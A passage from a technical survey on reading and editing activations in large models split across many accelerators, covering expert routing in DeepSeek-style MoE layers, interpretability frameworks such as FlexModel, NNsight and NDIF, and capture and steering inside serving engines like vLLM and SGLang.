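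In the 320-accelerator decode unit, attention runs in 80 groups of four. Each of 256 accelerators holds one routed expert per MoE layer, and the other 64 hold copies of busy experts and of the shared expert. The software treats the shared expert as a ninth expert selected for every token. Vectors travel directly between sender and receiver.

A hook that captured expert 130 on rank 16 during prefill will therefore need a counterpart on another machine for the generated tokens. If the shared expert runs on the token's own rank, its output is a separate tensor there. In DeepSeek's decode layout, its output is instead sent like any other expert's, and the combine step adds it to the rest.

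### What a hook can read

For one token in one MoE layer, the following values exist somewhere in the system.

| Activation | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Router scores | 256 numbers | token's rank |
| Selected experts and gate weights | 8 numbers each | token's rank |
| Expert input | 7,168 numbers | ranks of the selected experts |
| Expert neurons | 2,048 numbers per expert | rank of that expert |
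| Expert output | 7,168 numbers per expert | rank of that expert |
| Total after the combine step | 7,168 numbers | token's rank |

The data in the first two rows take few resources to save and are already in token order, so they are the easiest to collect from a large MoE model. However, they do not show what an expert contributed. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that a selected expert may still return a vector near zero. An expert with a gate weight of 0.4 and an output of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.04, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 5 adds a vector of length 0.5. A researcher therefore needs each expert's output to compute g_i·E_i(u) and rank experts by what they add to the residual stream.

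That output sits in a batch that the receiving rank has regrouped by expert. On rank 16, part of the batch might look like this:

| Row | Expert | Token's rank | Index on that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 130 | 13 | 476 |
| 2 | 131 | 13 | 476 |
| 3 | 131 | 27 | 90 |
| 4 | 135 | 13 | 476 |

The tensor contains only the rows of activations. The last two columns come from the indices that the dispatch step creates to send the results back. Without these indices, a researcher cannot tell which token a row belongs to. Token 1,500 of prompt 3 appears in three rows here, and those rows may move if another user's prompt joins the batch. A patch that replaces row 1 by number would then change a different token.

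In many engines, such a hook also has nowhere to attach, because they compute all experts on a rank in one grouped operation. Some also include the weighted addition in that operation. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a single kernel (a program that runs on the accelerator as one unit) that handles computation, communication and memory access for the whole MoE module. PyTorch calls the hook before or after this kernel, when the individual expert outputs either don't exist yet or have already been summed.

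A researcher can get around this in two ways. An expert processes each token independently, so the researcher can save u on the token's rank, load that expert's weights separately and recompute E_i(u). The recomputation should include any 8-bit rounding that the engine applies. Alternatively, the researcher can run the layer again on the same input with one gate weight set to zero and the other seven unchanged. The difference between the two totals is g_i·E_i(u), apart from rounding. This works with a fused kernel if it accepts gate weights as an input, but it takes an extra pass for each expert measured.

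### Why reading one rank fails

Code that saves the residual stream from rank 0 alone works for the first stage of Llama 3.1 405B at TP 8. In the prefill example, the same code saves only the first 1,024 tokens of prompt 0, because the other 31 ranks hold the remaining 31/32 of the batch. The missing data is easy to overlook because the saved tensor has the expected width and contains correct activations. A steering vector computed from it would reflect only the opening of a single prompt.

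Collecting from every rank can also be wrong. Without sequence parallelism, the four ranks of an attention group would each hold a full copy of their group's tokens. A gather over all 32 ranks would then return every token four times, so a researcher would need to read only one rank per group. This requires knowing how many attention groups there are and whether the ranks within a group split the tokens or duplicate them. The simplest test is to send prompts with a known number of tokens and count the rows captured on each rank.

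A rank whose group currently has no prompt must still take part in every exchange, because tokens from other groups may be routed to its experts. Its attention hooks may receive an empty or filler batch, which the researcher has to discard. DeepSeek also processes two micro-batches at once during prefill, computing one while the other's vectors are in transit. Hook calls from the two alternate, so the labels recommended for pipelines in the previous section are just as necessary here.

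### Logical and physical experts

The example placed expert 130 on rank 16 because 130 divided by 8 is 16, rounded down. This rule would often fail in DeepSeek's service. During prefill, each rank has room for one expert besides its original eight, and DeepSeek fills these 32 places with copies of the busiest experts. It updates which experts it copies periodically, for instance every ten minutes, and rearranges the experts within each node to even out the load.

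An expert therefore has a logical number, which identifies its weights, and one or more physical slots, where those weights are currently stored. With nine slots per rank, expert 130 might be in slot 146 on rank 16 (16 × 9 + 2), with a copy in slot 188 on rank 20. A researcher who reads 146 from an engine's internal record and treats it as an expert number would attribute the activity to expert 146, which has different weights. A hook on slot 146 alone would also miss every token that the engine sent to the copy.

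*RoutePack* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes software that moves experts between ranks during training and keeps a separate map from logical experts to slots for each layer. A move changes only the map, not the choice of logical experts, which is why systems that replay recorded routing store logical expert numbers. Researchers should store logical numbers too, and save the current map with any activation they capture on an expert's rank. DeepSeek was exploring a scheme that would decide, before each layer's exchange, which of up to 16 experts on an accelerator to use. Under such a scheme, saving the map once per run would not be enough.

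### What a hook can change

An edit to the residual stream before the MoE layer should be made on the token's own rank. With sequence parallelism, there is only one copy to edit. Without it, all four ranks of the attention group must make the same edit, or their copies will diverge as in the Llama example. The edit changes both the router's scores and the experts' input, so different experts may run. If a researcher edits u after routing but before dispatch, the eight experts already selected process the edited vector. Routing is still computed afresh in later layers.

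DeepSeek-V4 complicates the first kind of edit. Its report describes a residual stream made of several vectors per token, which a learned mapping mixes into one input for each block. Adding v to that input affects only that block. To steer the stream itself, a researcher has to decide how to distribute v among the vectors.

Changes to the scores, the selected set and the gate weights should also be made on the token's rank, before dispatch. They don't have to be sent to the other ranks in advance, because those ranks process whatever arrives. But if several ranks of an attention group each compute the routing for the same token, they must get the same result. The selected set must contain eight different logical experts. The edit should be made before the engine converts these to physical slots, because otherwise an expert the researcher meant to remove could still run through its copy.

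Setting a gate weight to zero removes an expert's contribution without changing where the token is sent. If two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, setting the second to zero leaves 0.6·E1(u), or 1.0·E1(u) if the software rescales the remaining weight. Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, used the rescaled version on DeepSeek-R1, which has V3's architecture, in a modified vLLM on one machine with eight accelerators. If the expert is instead removed before selection, the router selects another expert in its place.

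To change a single expert's output, the hook must run on every rank that holds a copy of that expert and use the dispatch indices to find the right rows. The effect of the edit depends on whether the engine has already applied the gate weight. Adding v to one expert's unweighted output changes the layer's total by g_i·v. Adding v to the unweighted outputs of all eight routed experts changes the total by v, because the weights sum to one. The same hook after the weighting adds 8v, and a hook on the three node sums in the example adds 3v. If the goal is to add a fixed vector to the layer's output, it is safer to add it to the total after the combine step.

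### Forcing experts in or out

Researchers often want to choose the experts themselves while leaving the rest of the router's work intact. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, use a formula that they take from earlier work on steering MoE models. Let z be the router's raw outputs, A⁺ the experts to force in and A⁻ the experts to keep out. They first compute r = log softmax(z), where softmax turns the outputs into probabilities that sum to one, and then set

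r̃_i = max_j r_j + ε, if i is in A⁺

r̃_i = min_j r_j − ε, if i is in A⁻

r̃_i = r_i, otherwise

with a small positive ε. The router then continues as usual with softmax, top-k selection and rescaling. The formula works as intended if A⁺ contains at most k experts and at least k experts remain outside A⁻. It never touches shared experts.

Forcing an expert to run also gives it a large weight. Suppose four experts have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and two run. If a researcher promotes the fourth, its value rises from 0.05 to just above that of the first, and each of the two receives a weight of about 0.5. If the researcher instead blocks the first expert, the second and third run with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also considers deactivation the milder intervention, because it removes one of many options, while activation fills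 one of a few places. The paper's method draws ε at random with a tiny spread, so ranks that compute routing for the same token need to use the same draw.

Sources disagree on how far to lower an unwanted expert's router logit. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) warns that a value such as −1,000,000 flattens the weights of the selected experts, and uses the minimum instead. The rescaled weights are e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over the selected experts, so in exact arithmetic an excluded expert's value cancels out. Using the minimum is harmless, but the formula does not support the paper's reason for it.

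Wang and colleagues tested models of up to 120 billion parameters and wrote their formula for softmax routers. The formula fails on DeepSeek-V3 for three reasons. Softmax gives the same result if all its inputs shift by the same amount, so replacing z with log-probabilities is harmless in a softmax router, but it changes the output of a sigmoid. If all 256 experts have equal raw outputs, each log-probability is −5.55, and its sigmoid is about 0.004 whatever the original score was. The biases would then largely decide which experts run.

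The bias is also added after the score is computed, so raising an expert's score may not be enough to select it. Suppose two experts run, and three have scores of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66 with no bias, while a fourth has a score of 0.20 and a bias of −0.10. If the researcher raises the fourth's score to 0.70, its selection value is only 0.60, and it still does not run. Finally, the node limit can exclude a promoted expert if the other experts in its group have low scores.

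The edit should therefore apply to the selection values c_i = s_i + b_i, after the node limit:

c̃_i = max_j c_j + ε, if i is in A⁺

c̃_i = min_j c_j − ε, if i is in A⁻

c̃_i = c_i, otherwise

The eight highest c̃_i determine the selected set, and the gate weights still come from the unedited scores s_i. Since c̃ never enters the weights, code can use infinite values in place of the maximum and minimum:

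```python
s = torch.sigmoid(u @ E.T)          # scores, one row per token
c = apply_node_limit(s + b)         # excluded groups become -inf
c[:, promote] = float("inf")
c[:, remove] = float("-inf")
chosen = c.topk(8, dim=-1).indices  # logical expert numbers
g = s.gather(-1, chosen)
g = g / g.sum(-1, keepdim=True)
```

The four surviving groups contain 128 experts, so `remove` must leave at least eight of them available. An expert promoted from a fifth group can send the token to more nodes than the model ever used in training, and an engine whose communication relies on the node limit may reject this or fail.

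With this version, a promoted expert keeps its natural weight. An expert with a score of 0.10, running beside one with 0.90, gets a weight of 0.1. To give it a stronger weight, the researcher can replace its score with the highest s_j before computing g, which makes both weights 0.5. Because selection and weighting are changed separately, the researcher can test selection alone, which is harder with a softmax router. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) added 8 to the router's raw output for a chosen expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller MoE model. This raised the expert's weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for the top expert normally, so the effect could come from the choice of expert or from its weight.

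The same addition would have a far weaker effect in DeepSeek-V3. A sigmoid score cannot exceed 1, so if the other seven selected experts each score 0.5, the chosen expert's weight is at most 1/(1 + 3.5) = 0.22. Researchers therefore cannot reuse a steering strength from one type of router on the other.

### Overloading a rank

Routing is uneven even without edits. Shen and colleagues recorded this in two MoE models during reinforcement learning, with the experts spread over eight ranks. In the larger, 124-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert received 10.2 times an even share of tokens, but the busiest rank received only 1.64 times the average because each rank held 64 experts per layer. In the smaller model, with 16 experts per rank, the figures were 6.5 and 2.35. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* also distinguishes balance between experts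 from balance between devices.

No rank can finish the layer until all outputs have come back, so the load on the busiest rank determines how long the others wait. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues found that the computing time of a rank's experts grew roughly in proportion to the rank's total number of tokens. How those tokens were distributed among the rank's experts hardly mattered. For one batch of 81,830 tokens, an even distribution was only 3.8% faster than the real one, in which the busiest expert received eight times the average number of tokens.

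An intervention can produce a much greater imbalance. The prefill example has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 tokens, each of which selects eight experts, so with even routing each expert receives 1,024 tokens and each rank 8,192. If a researcher forces expert 130 for every token and the expert has no copies, it receives all 32,768 tokens, 32 times its normal load. The other seven experts on rank 16 still receive about 900 each, so the rank processes about 39,000 tokens, 4.8 times the average. In the decode layout, each accelerator holds only one expert, so the accelerator with expert 130 has 32 times its normal load.

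A slow layer is the mildest consequence. The receiving rank also needs memory for the extra tokens, and an engine that reserves a fixed amount may stop with an error. Some MoE systems, though not DeepSeek-V3, drop tokens that exceed an expert's capacity, so some tokens would silently skip the expert the researcher had forced. Researchers can check for this by comparing the number of rows that arrive at the expert with the number of tokens sent.

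An engine that duplicates busy experts may also react to the surge that the intervention causes at expert 130. It would copy the expert to other ranks and change the map from logical experts to slots mid-experiment. Hooks on expert ranks would then miss some of the data. A researcher can prevent this by freezing the placement until the experiment ends, or by spreading the edited tokens over batches in which most tokens route normally.

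## Accounts of research frameworks that reach into sharded models

The two derivations above required converting head numbers, counting copies and adding partial sums by hand. Research frameworks do this in software, so a researcher can write a hook as if the whole model were on one accelerator. Their developers have mostly built and tested them on dense models. Tensor parallelism is fairly easy to hide because, unlike expert parallelism, it divides an activation in the same way for every prompt.

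### Gather, edit and scatter in FlexModel

FlexModel, which Choi and colleagues released in 2023, wraps a PyTorch model that another library has already distributed. The researcher gives it the model, an empty dictionary for saved activations, and the sizes of the tensor, pipeline and data-parallel groups. To access a module's activations, the researcher creates a HookFunction with the module's name, the shape of its full output and, optionally, an editing function. The shape only needs values for the dimensions that are split across ranks.

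Take head 37 of Llama 3.1 405B, which sits on rank 2 as local head 5 at TP 8. In FlexModel's format, an editing function that removes it could look like this:

```python
def remove_head(current_module, inputs, save_ctx, modules):
    inputs[..., 37*128:38*128] = 0
    return inputs
```

The researcher would register the hook with the expected shape `(None, None, 16384)`. Each rank holds 2,048 of those numbers. When the hook runs, every rank takes its piece out of the module's output, and the ranks gather the pieces across the tensor-parallel group and then across the data-parallel copies. Rank 0 copies the complete tensor to CPU memory and runs the editing function. A scatter then reverses the two gathers, and each rank puts its edited piece back before the model continues.

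Head numbers now run from 0 to 127, as they would on one accelerator. The function runs only once, so a steering hook adds αv once and a noise hook draws one set of random numbers. Partial sums are still a danger because they have the expected shape, so a shape check does not catch them. A row-split layer's output is safe to edit this way only if the module performs its all-reduce before the hook runs.

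Choi and colleagues demonstrated the software by searching Llama 2 70B for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the last time. They repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens to make a 100-token prompt, and scored each head by its attention to the token 49 places back. The candidates were in the middle layers. The model ran on four A100 accelerators with fully sharded data parallelism, in which the ranks store pieces of the weights and exchange them before each computation. Each rank computes complete activations for its own prompts, so the search tested gathering activations across data-parallel ranks, but not reassembling heads or neurons. For tensor parallelism, the paper has only a timing test on an artificial stack of 32 linear layers, also on four accelerators.

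The FlexModel paper promised continued support and new features. The papers on the two later frameworks described below do not mention FlexModel in their reviews of earlier tools, so it seems to have had little influence on those frameworks.

### The intervention graph

FlexModel assumes that the researcher has the accelerators and has already loaded the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues separate the experiment from the machine that runs it. Their library, NNsight, turns the researcher's code into a description of the experiment, and their service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), executes that description on a model it keeps loaded. In NNsight, the removal of head 37 at the last token of a prompt takes a few lines:

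```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel
lm = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-405B")
heads = lm.model.layers[20].self_attn.o_proj
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    heads.input[:, -1, 37*128:38*128] = 0
    out = lm.output.save()
```

The second line loads only a "meta" version of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights, so a laptop can prepare an experiment on a model with 405 billion parameters. Inside the `with` block, `heads.input` is a placeholder, and each operation on it adds a node to a graph rather than running immediately. When the block ends, NNsight converts the graph to JSON and sends it to NDIF.

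The formal definition starts from the model's own computation graph, which consists of values V, operations A and the edges between them. An edit is a second small graph with values V′ and operations A′. Two sets of edges join it to the model:

getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter carries a value from the model into the edit, and a setter carries a result back. In the example, the getter takes the head outputs to the operation that zeroes 128 of them, and the setter returns the changed vector to the output matrix. Within one edit, the value the edit starts from cannot depend, even indirectly, on the operation that receives the result. This rules out copying an activation from layer 100 back to layer 20 in a single run. An NNsight session makes this possible by sending several runs as one request and letting later runs use values from earlier ones without a download in between.

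On the server, NNsight attaches ordinary PyTorch hooks to the modules that the graph mentions and removes them afterwards. It deletes each intermediate value once no remaining graph node uses it, unless the researcher has called `.save()`. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B takes 134 MB per layer for a 4,096-token prompt, but if the graph computes the logit difference, the server needs to return only one number.

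The graph also makes sharing a model safer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast NDIF with Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, which runs arbitrary code from researchers and therefore needs a separate copy of the model for each of them. NDIF accepts only graphs, and its users can't change the stored weights. According to the paper's appendix, requests from different users take turns on the same loaded model, though the main text describes the users as working concurrently. Combining requests in one forward pass was still a plan.

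Deferred execution makes debugging harder because the values do not exist when the researcher writes the code. NNsight can run the graph on fake tensors, which have a shape and a number format but no content. This catches an out-of-range index but can't catch a hook that reads the wrong vector of the right width, which was the more common problem in the derivations above.

### How NDIF presents a split model

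Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe tensor parallelism for Llama 3.1 405B across many ranks, which they call shards. NDIF starts with the meta version of the model and replaces its modules with parallel ones as it loads the weights piece by piece, so no machine has to hold all the weights at once. Shard 0 receives each request and passes the complete intervention graph to the others. Every shard then executes the graph, although each holds only a slice of the parameters.

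NDIF stores divided activations as DTensors, a PyTorch type that records how the ranks divide a tensor. Before a value enters the graph, NDIF notes this placement and gathers the full tensor from the shards. After the graph operates on the tensor, NDIF divides the result in the same way. A DTensor can also label values as partial sums, which can't be identified from a tensor's shape alone. Shard 0 sends the saved results back to the researcher.

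NDIF follows a similar order of steps to FlexModel, but it runs the researcher's operations on every shard instead of only on rank 0. This means no single rank makes the others wait, but each shard needs enough memory for the complete tensor, and random operations must produce the same numbers on every shard.

This approach suits activations that are split across ranks into equal, predictable pieces. Under expert parallelism, a framework would also have to collect the dispatch indices, because a gather alone would not preserve which token each row belongs to. FlexModel maps ranks along tensor, pipeline and data-parallel axes but has no expert axis, and NDIF's account of distributed execution does not cover expert parallelism either. NNsight accesses a model through its PyTorch modules, so it can't read a single expert's output where one kernel computes the outputs of all the experts.

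### Engines and hosted models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list the serving engine vLLM among systems that give no access to a model's internals. NNsight's developers have since added a way to run models inside vLLM. How much this helps with the largest models depends on which splitting methods it supports. *vLLM-Lens* describes a competing tool as the only one its developers know of that supports all four of pipeline, tensor, expert and data parallelism. If they are right, NNsight's vLLM support lacks at least one of these methods.

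Llama 3.1 405B would be awkward to run without pipeline parallelism. A backend with only tensor parallelism would have to split every layer across all 16 accelerators, so each of the model's 252 all-reduces would cross the network between nodes. According to vLLM, the common practice is to use tensor parallelism within each node and pipeline parallelism across nodes. The Ray software presents the machines to vLLM as one cluster, but it does not make the network between them faster. An engine without expert parallelism can still run an MoE model by splitting every expert's matrices with tensor parallelism. The token's vector then stays where it is, and the layout follows the table for dense models.

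According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, NDIF is a joint project of Northeastern University and the Delta computing cluster at the University of Illinois, and it offers researchers free remote access. Its paper includes thanks to the early testers of a pilot programme on Llama 3.1 405B, although its timing comparisons stop at 70 billion parameters. The appendix contains sample code for training a linear probe on the 405B model, but the probe takes 4,096 numbers as input, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, while the larger model's residual stream has 16,384. The code therefore illustrates the interface but would fail if run as printed.

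NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives examples that include Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, an older 6-billion-parameter language model and an image generator. The page also offers to load other models on demand, and the examples don't establish what the service can load on a given day. The largest of the four, Llama 3.1 405B, is dense. The only MoE language model, gpt-oss-20B, is small enough for one accelerator, so neither example demonstrates access to experts spread over several machines.

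### Capture without gathering

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, take a narrower approach. They add capture and steering to models that DeepSpeed, a library for distributed training and inference, runs with tensor parallelism. Their tool is built around the logit lens, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. For the residual stream h after layer l, it computes

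logits = W_out·norm(h)

with the model's own final normalisation and output matrix. A researcher can then see at which layer the eventual answer becomes the most likely one.

The software replaces each chosen layer with a wrapper that exposes the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. The model generates text with its normal key-value cache, and at each step the wrapper saves these vectors for the newest token only. After generation finishes, the software projects the vectors for all saved tokens to the vocabulary in one batch. It never needs single heads or neurons, only these vectors, and every rank has complete copies of them after the all-reduce. A tool that reads them at that point doesn't have to gather anything from other ranks.

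Delaying the projection saves memory because a residual vector is much shorter than a list of logits. For 1,500 generated tokens on Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, each type of activation takes

1,500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.97 GB

or 5.9 GB for all three types. Storing the logits for a vocabulary of 128,000 would take about 31 GB per type. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B gives 6.2 GB of residual vectors per type. The saving comes with a restriction, since the wrapper does not keep activations for the earlier tokens of the prompt. A study of how the model reads a question would need a different capture step.

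The projection can make an undecided early layer look fairly confident in the charts, because the software keeps only the k highest logits and calculates probabilities among those k tokens. If the top three tokens have true probabilities of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, a chart with k = 3 would show 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Desai and colleagues report that the last layers of Llama 3.1 70B reach "near-total probability" for one token, but the chart uses k = 3, so that probability is relative to the top three tokens and not the whole vocabulary.

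Their steering vector is the difference between activations from two contrasting sequences, scaled to length 1. Adding it during generation needs no extra forward pass. The paper is unclear about where the vector is added. One passage adds it to the attention output, while others place the edit after the normalisation and before the feed-forward block. This matters because an edit to the normalised vector reaches only the next block. The paper reports no comparison of steered activations between a split and an unsplit model. Llama 3.1 8B fits on one of their accelerators, so the comparison was possible, and it would have ruled out the possibility that the vector was added once per rank.

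Desai and colleagues tested five dense models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on a single node with four 48 GB accelerators. On multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as power-seeking, they found that steering at layer 35 of the 70B model shifted answers steadily as α grew. Their table of steering results lists layers 35 and 62 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers. The caption of a speed table still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured ones. The design is easy to follow and rebuild, but these errors are a reason to check the numbers before relying on them.

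The paper describes its method as working at "frontier model scale". Its largest test model needs about 140 GB for its 16-bit weights, roughly a sixth of what Llama 3.1 405B needs. None of the tests involved a second node, a pipeline or a router.

### Conditions for gradients

Desai and colleagues' tool works only at inference. FlexModel and NNsight can also read and change gradients, which researchers need for attribution patching and for training probes inside the model. When a researcher writes `.grad` after a value in NNsight, the library attaches a backward hook to that tensor. The gradient becomes another node in the graph, and the researcher can save it, double it or set it to zero. If the weights are frozen, the researcher first has to turn on gradient tracking for the activation in PyTorch.

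To compute gradients on a split model, every step between the activation and the final measurement needs a backward version, including the communication between ranks. Gathering is a common source of error. Suppose two ranks each hold one neuron, gather both values, and compute the same measurement, 2 times the first neuron plus 5 times the second. The correct gradient is (2, 5), but if the backward version of the gather adds up the gradients from both ranks before splitting the result between them, the ranks receive 4 and 10. With eight ranks, the gradients would be eight times too large. Each rank should instead keep its own slice of the gradient when all ranks compute the same measurement. Adding is correct when each rank computes a different part of it.

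The researcher can detect this factor by comparing the result with a run on one accelerator. The researcher can also change one activation slightly, rerun the forward pass, and check whether the measurement changes by the amount the gradient predicts. This test also works on the full-size model.

In a pipeline, the last stage has to send gradients back to the earlier ones, so all ranks must take part even if the researcher wants a gradient from just one layer. In an MoE layer, each expert's rank needs the gradient for every token it processed, which takes another pair of all-to-alls. Training software includes these steps, but a kernel written only for serving may have no backward version, in which case gradients can't pass through it.

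Even a correct gradient does not account for changes in routing. In the background section's example, the second expert's score of 0.58 is slightly too low for the expert to run, so the gradient for that score is zero. Attribution patching would estimate that raising the score to 0.61 has no effect, even though that would change which experts run. This limitation comes from top-k selection and would also exist on a single accelerator.

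### The cost of whole tensors

A framework that accepts any PyTorch operation gathers the full activation tensor, because the operation might use any part of it. In one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the feed-forward activations for a prompt of 4,096 tokens take 436 MB, and each rank holds 55 MB of that at TP 8. If every rank gathers the full tensor, each receives another 382 MB over the links within the node. A hand-written hook that changes one neuron doesn't need to move any activations between ranks. In FlexModel, the other ranks also wait while rank 0 runs the editing function, and Choi and colleagues found that copying activations to CPU memory slowed the model more than gathering them did.

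Hooks also require the model's code to produce each activation as a separate tensor. Fast engines avoid this by merging steps, so researchers who want access to every module tend to run plainer, slower model code.

Computing gradients takes the most memory, because the forward pass must keep many activations until the backward pass reaches them. Korthikanti and colleagues' estimate of 13 units per layer and rank, described earlier, allows a rough calculation. One unit is one byte for each token and each entry of the residual stream, or 67 MB for 4,096 tokens on Llama 3.1 405B. Each layer then takes about 870 MB on every rank, and the 63 layers of a pipeline stage take 55 GB. The weights already occupy about 51 GB of an 80 GB accelerator, so these activations would not fit. Sequence parallelism would shrink them to about 18 GB, which would fit. The true figures for Llama will differ, since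 its feed-forward block is not the one in the estimate and frozen weights require fewer stored values.

Software can save more memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. PyTorch then runs the forward hooks a second time. A hook that appends activations to a list will store duplicates, and a hook that adds random noise must add the same noise again, or the gradients won't match the forward pass the researcher measured.

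## Accounts of capture and steering inside serving engines

The frameworks in the previous section mostly run a model's ordinary PyTorch code. Researchers who study trillion-parameter models have moved to serving engines, mainly vLLM and SGLang, because these already contain the splitting methods, communication code and fast kernels that such models need. Low throughput alone can make ordinary PyTorch code impractical. Goodfire wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking. Collecting those activations would take 347 days at 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of naive throughput.

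Capturing activations inside the serving engine also improves accuracy, because the same weights can produce slightly different activations in another program. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, lists such mismatches as a source of bugs for people who collect activations with Hugging Face's Transformers library and use them in vLLM. The older alternative was to patch vLLM by hand, which meant repairing the patch whenever vLLM's internals changed and often turning off some of vLLM's features.

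Serving engines are fast because they process many requests in each forward pass and run as little Python as possible. Both methods break the five-line hook from the background section.

### Several requests in one tensor

An engine assembles a new batch for every forward pass, a technique called continuous batching. It places the tokens of all current requests end to end in one flat tensor, with one row per token. Suppose requests A, B and C have prompts of 5, 3 and 4 tokens. On Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream is then a tensor of 12 rows and 16,384 columns. Rows 0 to 4 belong to A, rows 5 to 7 to B and rows 8 to 11 to C. The engine records the boundaries as 0, 5, 8 and 12, and a hook needs them to steer only B:

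```python
starts = [0, 5, 8, 12]
i = request_ids.index("B")              # 1
h[starts[i]:starts[i+1]] += alpha * v   # rows 5, 6 and 7
```

Attention masks prevent tokens in one request from attending to tokens in another, so the edit affects only B. Code written for a tensor with separate prompt and token dimensions can select the wrong values from the flat tensor without raising an error. For example, `h[:, -1]` selects the last of each token's 16,384 numbers instead of the last token of every prompt, and `h[1]` returns the second token of A instead of the second prompt.

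The boundaries can change with every pass. Once the engine has processed the three prompts, each request adds one token per pass, so the boundaries become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and B is in row 1. If A finishes first, B may move to row 0. A hook therefore has to look up the request's identifier and the current boundaries each time it runs.

Engines also cut long prompts into chunks to limit the memory and time that one pass takes. If the limit in the example were 10 tokens, the first two passes could look like this:

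| Pass | Boundaries | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 5, 8, 10 | prompt tokens 0–4 | prompt tokens 0–2 | prompt tokens 0–1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 4 | new token 5 | new token 3 | prompt tokens 2–3 |

Many probes read the last token of the prompt. A hook that takes each request's last row in the first pass gets that token for A and B, but for C it gets token 1, which is in the middle of the prompt. The vector for C's last token is in row 3 of the next pass. A token's position in its prompt is the number of that prompt's tokens processed in earlier passes plus the token's index within the current chunk. For C's last token, this is 2 + 1 = 3.

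The second pass also mixes the two phases, since A and B are in decode while C is still in prefill. Goodfire warns that some of SGLang's metadata fields, such as `seq_lens`, mean different things in the two phases. For example, a field might hold each request's row count in the current batch during prefill, but each request's total length so far during decode. In the first decode step after an undivided prefill, it would then contain 6, 4 and 5. Code that treats these as row counts would try to read 15 rows from a tensor that has three.

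When a new prompt begins like an earlier one, prefix caching lets the engine reuse the stored keys and values and skip the shared tokens, so the new run has no activations to capture for them. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a store that keeps activations next to the key-value cache for systems that need both. Keys and values from a steered request also contain the effect of the edit, so an unsteered request that reuses them would be partly steered. The simplest protection is to turn prefix caching off for the experiment.

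### Recorded graphs

Each step of a forward pass normally requires the CPU to launch a kernel on the accelerator. During decode the kernels are short, so launching them takes a noticeable share of the time. A CUDA graph records the whole sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single launch. *CoRun* (2026) explains that the operations, memory addresses and launch settings must stay the same between replays. Engines therefore record graphs for a set of batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. A batch of 31 tokens can use the graph for 32, with one masked padding token.

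A hook is Python code, and a replay does not run Python. A hook attached after the engine has recorded its graphs therefore never runs during a replay. A hook attached earlier runs while the engine records, but the graph keeps only the operations that the hook launched on the accelerator. The line `saved.append(output.clone())` would add one entry to the list during recording, and every replay would then overwrite that entry's values in memory. With a steering hook, the graph would keep adding the vector, but with the α and the rows that applied during recording, even after B had moved to another row.

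The remedy is to record an operation that reads its instructions from a fixed place in memory. For the token in row t, the graph can compute

h′_t = h_t + m_t·αv

where m_t is 1 for rows to steer and 0 for the rest. In the example, the engine writes (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) before the prefill pass and (0, 1, 0) before the first decode pass. The operation stays the same and only the numbers change. If the decode graph has room for four rows, the mask becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), so that the filler row stays unedited. A capture tool has to discard that row as well.

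Prompt lengths vary too much for an engine to record a graph for each one, so prefill commonly runs in eager mode, with separate kernel launches, while decode uses graphs (*CoRun*). *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) instead follows SGLang and breaks the prefill graph at every attention operation. When prefill is eager and decode uses graphs, an ordinary hook may work on the prompt but stop working when the model starts to generate. The output can still look steered, because the edit to the prompt persists in the key-value cache. Counting hook calls exposes the failure, because the count stops growing after prefill.

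### Steering and capture in vLLM-Lens

The UK AI Security Institute's *vLLM-Lens* is a plugin that changes vLLM at three points. It first intercepts the request. The researcher names the layers to capture in an extra argument, `output_residual_stream`, or supplies steering vectors in `apply_steering_vectors`. Each vector comes with its target layers, a scale, optional token positions and a norm-matching option. The plugin reads these arguments, attaches PyTorch hooks if none are in place yet, and sends the vectors to vLLM's worker processes, normally one per accelerator.

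During the forward pass, the hooks read the boundaries between requests from `query_start_loc` in vLLM's metadata and the request identifiers, in batch order, from `req_ids`. This lets them edit or copy the right rows, as in the example above. Steering runs on every tensor-parallel rank, which keeps the ranks' copies of the residual stream equal. Capture runs only on rank 0, where the hook moves the captured rows to CPU memory and compresses them losslessly.

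When vLLM finishes a request, the plugin intercepts the response and fetches the activations from the relevant workers. vLLM's scheduler often runs ahead and computes more tokens than the answer needs, so the plugin trims the surplus activations, just as vLLM trims the surplus tokens, and returns the rest with the text. Because each request carries its own instructions, one batch can contain a steered request, a request with capture and an ordinary one.

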